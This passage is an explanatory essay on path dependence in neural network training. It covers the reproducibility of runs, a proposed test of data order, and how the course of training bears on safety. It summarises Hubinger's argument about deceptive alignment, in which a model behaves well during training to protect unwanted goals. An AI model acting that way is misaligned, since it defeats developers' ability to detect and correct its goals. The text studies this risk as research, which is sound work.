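A seed and a description of the dataset are a poor substitute for a full record of the training run. In the PolyPythia runs, some shuffles differed from the documented ones, and retraining one model on a different number of processors produced a noticeably different model. Even with a full record, a rerun may not be identical, because some hardware operations aren't exactly repeatable. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis therefore recommend doing several runs with matched seeds and giving confidence intervals for any difference between them.

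With such a record, researchers can also test the effect of order directly:

1. Save the complete state of a run and record the next $W$ batches.
2. Make two copies. Train one on these batches in their original order and the other on the same batches in a new order.
3. Continue both runs under the same rules, and compare the finished models.

If $M$ is a measure of behavior, the estimated effect over $S$ seeds is

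$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\Big[M\big(f_j^{\text{reordered}}\big)-M\big(f_j^{\text{original}}\big)\Big].$$

The test holds the dataset and the starting state fixed, though the learning rate should also stay constant during the $W$ steps. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose the test but report no results from it. They also say that anyone who claims order makes no difference should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold. A few noisy runs without a significant difference don't meet this standard.

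### High and low path dependence

In 2022, the alignment researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger explained why the course of training could matter for safety. Many different models can fit the same training data, and they may behave differently in situations the data don't cover. The inductive biases of training are the tendencies that make it produce one of these models instead of another. Hebbar and Hubinger asked whether researchers can describe these biases without following training step by step.

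If path dependence is high, the features a network learns early affect which ones it learns later. An early feature can do a job well enough that the network never develops an alternative. Small changes early in training could then determine which goals a model forms, and a safety check halfway through would be good evidence about the finished model. If path dependence is low, training runs that develop differently still produce similar models. Researchers could predict the final model from general biases, such as a bias toward simple solutions, but a late reorganization of the network could invalidate an earlier safety check.

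Neither high nor low path dependence is better for safety in every respect. High path dependence makes early interventions more promising, but two companies following nearly the same procedure could then get models with different goals. Hebbar and Hubinger didn't take a position on which case is closer to the truth.

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, also from 2022, Hubinger analyzed high and low path dependence separately because, he said, researchers understand inductive biases so poorly. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to protect goals its developers don't want. Under high path dependence, the danger depends on what the model learns first. If it comes to understand the training process while its goals are still wrong, it may start behaving well to protect them, which reduces the pressure from training to correct them. Under low path dependence, the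 danger depends on whether a deceptive model is a simpler way to fit the data than an honest one. Hubinger concluded that the biases favor deception in both cases, so learning which case holds wouldn't remove his concern, though it would change which remedies make sense.

### Replies to the argument

One commenter was willing to bet that most current architectures have essentially no path dependence, because results replicate so well. Another replied with the example of a small network that separates points on a plane. Training it for about 100 steps with a penalty on large parameters, and then without the penalty, produced a different boundary from training without the penalty throughout, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The second commenter thought that almost all random starting points could lead to the same result while a simple, deliberate intervention led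 to a different one.

The first commenter accepted this but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the route hardly matters across the runs that would normally occur. By then they disagreed mostly about the term. The same distinction between normal runs and deliberately altered ones separates random shuffles from orders that a developer chooses. The example is also weak evidence about data order, since the intervention changed the training objective and not the data.

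A different objection concerns Hubinger's reasoning about high path dependence. A commenter took it to assume that every training step moves the model toward lower loss on all the training data. If so, the choice of batch for a given step makes no difference, and the resulting model could depend on which data are in the dataset without depending on their order.

In real training, each step follows the gradient of one batch, and steps on two batches generally don't commute, so the order of the batches can change the result. The order of the data is different from the order in which a network learns patterns. Even if every step used the whole dataset, a network could learn strong patterns before weak ones, and the early patterns could shape the later ones. The path of learning would then matter a great deal, although there would be no data order to change. Evidence that early features constrain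 later ones therefore doesn't show that moving alignment documents to the start of training would help.

In another reply, a commenter noted that induction heads, the parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns, form at around the same point in training across many model sizes and designs. This counts against path dependence, at least for that feature. A different commenter doubted that one answer holds for all of machine learning, and thought it more likely that some training methods are highly path dependent and others aren't. Developers could then choose between methods partly for this reason. The title of a 2025 physics talk, *Same features, different encodings*, suggests a similarly mixed answer. The talk compares networks that learn steadily with networks that first memorize their training data and only much later learn the general rule.

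Another commenter expected the most dangerous path dependence to come from reinforcement learning, where a model's behavior affects what it trains on next. A small early difference could then change all the later data. James Betker's claim that the dataset determines behavior would be hard to apply here, because the dataset would itself depend on the path training took.

### What would count as evidence for each side

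The most useful experiments would measure the trait in question, such as honesty on unfamiliar tasks, because models with equal loss can differ in such traits. Researchers could train many copies of a model on the same dataset and test each one halfway through. If path dependence is high, the copies should differ, and the halfway results should help predict the final ones. A brief early intervention, such as moving the same documents earlier at a constant learning rate, should also have an effect that survives long training on identical data. If the copies fall into separate groups, the effect of a small intervention should fade, while a larger one should move a copy permanently into another group.

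If path dependence is low, copies of a model that differ halfway through training should become alike by the end, even when the order of the data is deliberately changed. Someone who knew the dataset and the general biases of training should then be able to predict the final trait without seeing any intermediate version. Agreement among random seeds would be only weak evidence for this, because a carefully chosen order could still have an effect. Claiming low path dependence also means claiming that any remaining difference is unimportant, so the claim should meet Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's standard of fixing in advance the margin within which differences count as unimportant. Meeting that standard is harder than finding a single intervention whose effect lasts.
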